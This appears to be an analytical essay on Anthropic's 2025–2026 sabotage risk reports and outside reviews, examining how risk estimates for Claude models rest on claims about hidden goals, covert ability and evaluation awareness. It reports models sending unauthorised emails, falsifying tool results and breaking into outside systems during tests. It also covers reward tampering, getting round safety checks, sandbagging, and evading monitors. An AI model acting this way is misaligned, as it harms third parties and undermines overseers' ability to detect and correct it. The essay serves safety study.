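METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's overall conclusion and "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down to act on a simple bad motive, so Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't reveal. METR still thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and people's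 experience with earlier models.

### Coherent and context-dependent misalignment

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes a more elaborate argument about goals, distinguishing two ways a model might have a dangerous goal.

A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue it in most of its work, for example by routinely checking whether an important task gives it a chance to disable its monitoring. It would adapt its methods to the situation and, when it could, stop anyone from discovering the goal. A model with context-dependent misalignment takes on a dangerous goal in a narrow set of interactions, but does nothing to further or hide that goal in others.

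Coherent goals and context-dependent misalignment call for different evidence. A coherent goal should show up in many realistic tests unless the model conceals it, so the developer mostly has to worry about concealment. A model with context-dependent misalignment has nothing to conceal outside certain situations, so testers will see nothing wrong unless they happen to test one of them. If someone has poisoned the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it reads a certain phrase, thousands of tests without the phrase won't reveal the problem.

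### How the case for Opus 4.6 fits together

Anthropic made three claims: its current training methods are unlikely to produce a coherent dangerous goal, an extensive assessment found no evidence of one in Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from such an assessment. Anthropic considered none of these sufficient by itself, but concluded from all three that the chance of such a goal was very low. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, has the same structure.

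The claims make most sense as the ingredients of a Bayesian calculation, like the earlier one for an audit that finds nothing. The claim about training supplies the prior, p. The clean assessment is the observation. The claim about hiding concerns h, the chance that a model with a dangerous goal would get through the assessment anyway. If a model without such a goal always passes, then

P(dangerous goal | clean assessment) = p × h / (p × h + 1 − p).

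With an illustrative prior of 2 per cent, the result depends heavily on h.

| Chance that a model with a dangerous goal would pass | Chance of a dangerous goal after a clean assessment |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 2.0% |

If such a model would always pass, the assessment provides no information, however long it took.

Anthropic based its prior partly on its experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5, which it had deployed widely without seeing warning signs of a coherent misaligned goal. It considered the two models similar in training and ability. It also had Opus 4.5 score each reinforcement learning environment from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage power-seeking or attempts to influence the wider world. No environment scored above 18, excluding a small minority where the scoring failed to run. Anthropic's researchers had also found it hard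 to deliberately produce a coherently misaligned model. One model trained for a study of reward hacking misbehaved only in some settings, which looked more like a general tendency to misbehave than the pursuit of a goal.

The assessment did find that Opus 4.6 sometimes sent unauthorised emails to complete a task, acquired login credentials aggressively, or falsified the results of tools that had failed. Anthropic thought that most of the misbehaviour came from overeagerness and from pursuing strongly worded instructions too aggressively, and that "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks" explained the pattern well. Anthropic preferred this explanation because it didn't require a further goal that the model was actively hiding.

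Several kinds of evidence suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't have hidden such a goal. It still got dates wrong and accidentally deleted files, and a model that makes such mistakes would probably also make some while hiding a goal. When researchers told it to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time with its written reasoning monitored. Rewording its reasoning on mathematics problems didn't lower its scores, so the original wording didn't seem to carry hidden information. Audits had also caught most of the flaws planted in weaker models.

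Anthropic also tested whether the model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but had not managed to get the model's best performance and put little trust in the results. This gap is significant because very rare misbehaviour is one of the more obvious ways for a model to get through an assessment.

Anthropic conceded that its case against context-dependent misalignment was weaker and depended more on which scenarios it had tested. It knew of no way to rule out new forms of misalignment in untested scenarios, so it assumed that rare forms might exist and relied on its safeguards to contain them.

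### METR's objections

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers a version METR received in March 2026, again agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It also agreed with the claims about training and about the results of the assessment, but it rated the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide a misaligned goal as "Uncertain".

Their main reason was evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Many of the test scenarios were artificial, and METR expected that models could recognise this. METR also knew that the assessment had missed some misaligned behaviour, none of it severe, so it might have missed other problems too, possibly including worse ones. In the Bayesian calculation, this makes h uncertain. Raising h from 5 per cent to 50 per cent makes the resulting chance of a dangerous goal ten times as high.

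METR also had smaller doubts about the prior. It thought Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might differ too much in scale and training for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong reassurance about the newer one. The scoring had also failed on 4 per cent of the training environments, although Anthropic staff checked these and found them no more worrying than the rest.

METR objects that Anthropic never said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would count against its conclusion. This is one of METR's minor objections, but it may be the most useful to a forecaster. Unauthorised emails and falsified results were both compatible with the absence of a dangerous goal, and it isn't clear what behaviour would have been incompatible with it. An attribution that fits whatever the model does has the same fault as attributing goals to Dennett's lectern. Anthropic could have avoided this by stating in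 advance, for instance, that a model which only wants to finish its task should stop misbehaving once the task is done.

METR said it would have been less confident that overall risk was low if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against faults that appear often, partly because a model may be less likely to mistake real work for a test. It is weaker evidence against a model that does nothing noticeable for months to avoid being caught, a possibility Anthropic itself described. Anthropic thought current models were very unlikely to become misaligned in this way without some intermediate failures giving a warning.

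### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a model completes 10,000 independent tests without misbehaving. If it misbehaves with probability p in each test, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 in 10,000.

At that rate, a model that performs a million tasks a day would misbehave about 300 times daily. The developer would need about 3 million tests without misbehavior to lower the bound to one in a million. The tests would also have to be independent, since 10,000 versions of one scenario with the names changed may provide little more evidence than a single test.

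The bound covers only situations like those in the tests. If 1 per cent of real use is unlike anything tested, the model could pass every test and still misbehave every time in that 1 per cent. Its overall rate of misbehaviour would then be at least 1 in 100. Bellot and colleagues' results for agents in new settings were pessimistic for a similar reason.

If a model recognises tests, the record can be worthless even for familiar tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, discusses an experiment that shows how this might happen. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. The trained model cheated significantly less on a set of impossible programming problems when they were framed as a test for cheating. The framing made little difference to the model before that training.

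On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during tests run in outside environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six involved in the incidents (quoted in Willison, 2026). The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July.

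Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If all the runs had been alike and independent, a random sample of 10,000 would have contained none of the six about 65 per cent of the time. But a model could reach outside systems only in runs where someone had left the internet connection open, so the rate in those runs was presumably much higher. The average over all the runs is therefore a poor guide to what a model does when it has the opportunity.

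### Harm without a dangerous goal

Soon afterwards, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5, from Anthropic's more capable Mythos line, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. In both cases, the models ran without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks so that the testers could measure their full ability.

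Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary diagnosis of the models in the July disclosure. They started out believing that everything around them was simulated, and may have interpreted contrary evidence in a way that let them keep believing it, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve a narrow cybersecurity problem. The tests contributed too, because the prompts told Claude it had no internet access when it did, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

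If this diagnosis is right, the models did harm without having a dangerous goal. They were trying to complete an assigned task, the goal Anthropic had attributed to Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic judged then that such overeagerness was unlikely to contribute to the catastrophes it was considering, and these incidents weren't catastrophes. But a forecaster who accepted that attribution could have predicted trouble wherever breaking into a real system looked like the way to finish the task.

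Anthropic had not yet established to what extent the models knew that the systems were real, or whether they knowingly ignored signs that they were. As with the shutdown tests, several motives could explain the same actions, and Anthropic was rerunning the models in modified environments to tell the motives apart.

The incidents also bear on the claim that training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments, where a model can earn reward by cheating, helped cause them. During a freeze that began in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its production environments for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that had allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations'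 systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations.

The scores that Opus 4.5 gave in February may have measured the wrong thing. A narrow environment that doesn't reward seeking power can still train a model to get results by whatever means work.

### From "very low" to "low"

Before the incidents, Anthropic already had reason to raise its estimate of the risk. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a large advance on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they were doing. The update rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models. On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk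 from the company's most capable publicly available model as very low.

Three weeks later, the August report raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited the cybersecurity incidents.

| Date | Most capable models covered | Main grounds for confidence | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Unreliable on complex tasks, unable to hide reasoning reliably on them, unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Very low |
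| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dangerous coherent goal unlikely from training, not found, and hard to hide; limited ability to carry out complex plans covertly | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Evidence on training, and on the model's ability to reason opaquely, keep secrets and act carefully | Very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Strong covert abilities unlikely; expected harm from known misalignment low | Low |

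According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, the company raised the rating because the incidents had made it more uncertain, although it believed that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

This can be reasonable even if no single claim has become much weaker. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument for safety is sound and 1 in 100 if it isn't. A developer who is 99 per cent sure the argument is sound should put the overall chance at about 2 in 10,000, and one who is 90 per cent sure should put it at about 11 in 10,000. Almost all of that higher figure comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the 1 in 10,000 estimate would hardly change it.

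Mowshowitz points out that the risk ratings "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, and is inclined to call the risk medium. Without definitions, it is hard to say how large a change Anthropic made in August, or what would lead it to make another.

### From goals to covert abilities

The August report also reorganised the argument, putting claims about misalignment after its central claim that "models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A model with such capabilities could reason or act against its developer's wishes without being detected.

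The definition of misalignment also changed. The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, applies the term to a particular computation that a model performs in a particular context. Roughly, a computation is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Anthropic can therefore count harmful reasoning as misaligned without first deciding whether the model has a stable goal. This suits models whose goals vary with the prompt.

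For each kind of misalignment, the expected harm is

P(misalignment) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic adds up this quantity for misalignment it knows about, unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive (present over a broad range of inputs), and unknown severe misalignment that depends on context. In the February report, the term "coherent" combined this breadth with having a definite goal, and the August report separates the two.

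The formula shows why ruling out a pervasive dangerous goal can leave most of the risk in place. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring and safeguards would prevent half of its harm, while context-dependent misalignment has a 10 per cent chance and safeguards would prevent 99 per cent of its harm. If both would do equal harm without safeguards, the context-dependent kind contributes twice as much expected harm.

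Mowshowitz doubts that the distinction is very reassuring, because a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it. Anthropic would classify that problem as context-dependent, but the model would pass every test it recognised, just as a model with a coherent goal and good self-control would. Mowshowitz also objects to treating a list of eight routes to catastrophe as complete. Anthropic drew up the list and then explained how it had dealt with each item, so its success with those eight is weak evidence about a ninth that nobody thought of.

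It makes sense to put covert ability first because a developer can test it by instructing a model to hide something and counting how often it succeeds. If the developer instead instructs the model to reveal its real goals, nobody can be sure the answer is true. Low covert ability also makes other evidence more informative, because a model that can't hide its goals probably didn't hide them during the assessment.

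But this makes many parts of the case depend on one claim. Suppose three lines of evidence support a conclusion, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of being unsound. The chance that all three are unsound is 0.8 per cent. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the model has undetected covert abilities, which would invalidate all three, the chance that nothing supports the conclusion rises to nearly 6 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert ability were false.

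Within weeks, new test results cast doubt on that claim. On LinuxArena, a test of covert action, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had meanwhile switched to a stronger monitor model, which offset part of the gain. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection in 22 per cent of attempts when it couldn't reason first and 13.9 per cent when it could. Mythos Preview had reached 15 per cent in both settings against the older monitor, with similar effort to find the best prompt. Anthropic concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker and kept the rating at low.

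Anthropic continued to attribute goals to its models when examining known misbehaviour. Its internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 getting round safety checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. That is some reassurance about deliberate sabotage but less about recklessness, since the same motive was apparently behind the summer's incidents.

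### Weighing the argument from goals

The best reason to argue from goals is that nobody can test every action. A coding agent at a large company will meet combinations of files, permissions and instructions that no tester has thought of. A bound from 10,000 tests doesn't cover these, but a well-supported claim about what the agent is trying to do could, just as the passenger could predict arriving at the airport without considering every street. Anthropic pointed out another benefit in February. A model with no coherent dangerous goal is very unlikely to be systematically resisting its developer's attempts to study it, so the developer can put more trust in other test results.

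However, finding no evidence of a dangerous goal counts as evidence against one only if the goal would have shown up. The prior has the same problem, because it is based partly on the clean records of earlier models. If tests and ordinary use can't reveal a well-hidden goal, they couldn't have revealed one in those models either, so the developer's mistake affects both p and h.

For current models, this objection seems stronger than the case for relying on goals alone. Claims about goals can still be useful, but they need support from separate evidence about what a model can hide. With that support, they can reasonably lower an estimate of the risk of deliberate sabotage. They do little to lower the estimated risk that a model will break into someone else's computer to finish an assigned task.

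A model with something to hide might deliberately do badly on tests of its ability to hide it, which weakens the evidence from those tests. Anthropic argued in 2025 that Opus 4 would gain little by appearing weaker than it was, because people would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, arguing that a misaligned model might want to mislead researchers about longer-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity. Developers can make deliberate underperformance harder by training a model to succeed at hiding, so that holding back lowers its reward. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR noted that Anthropic's evidence on concealment didn't use strong methods of this kind.
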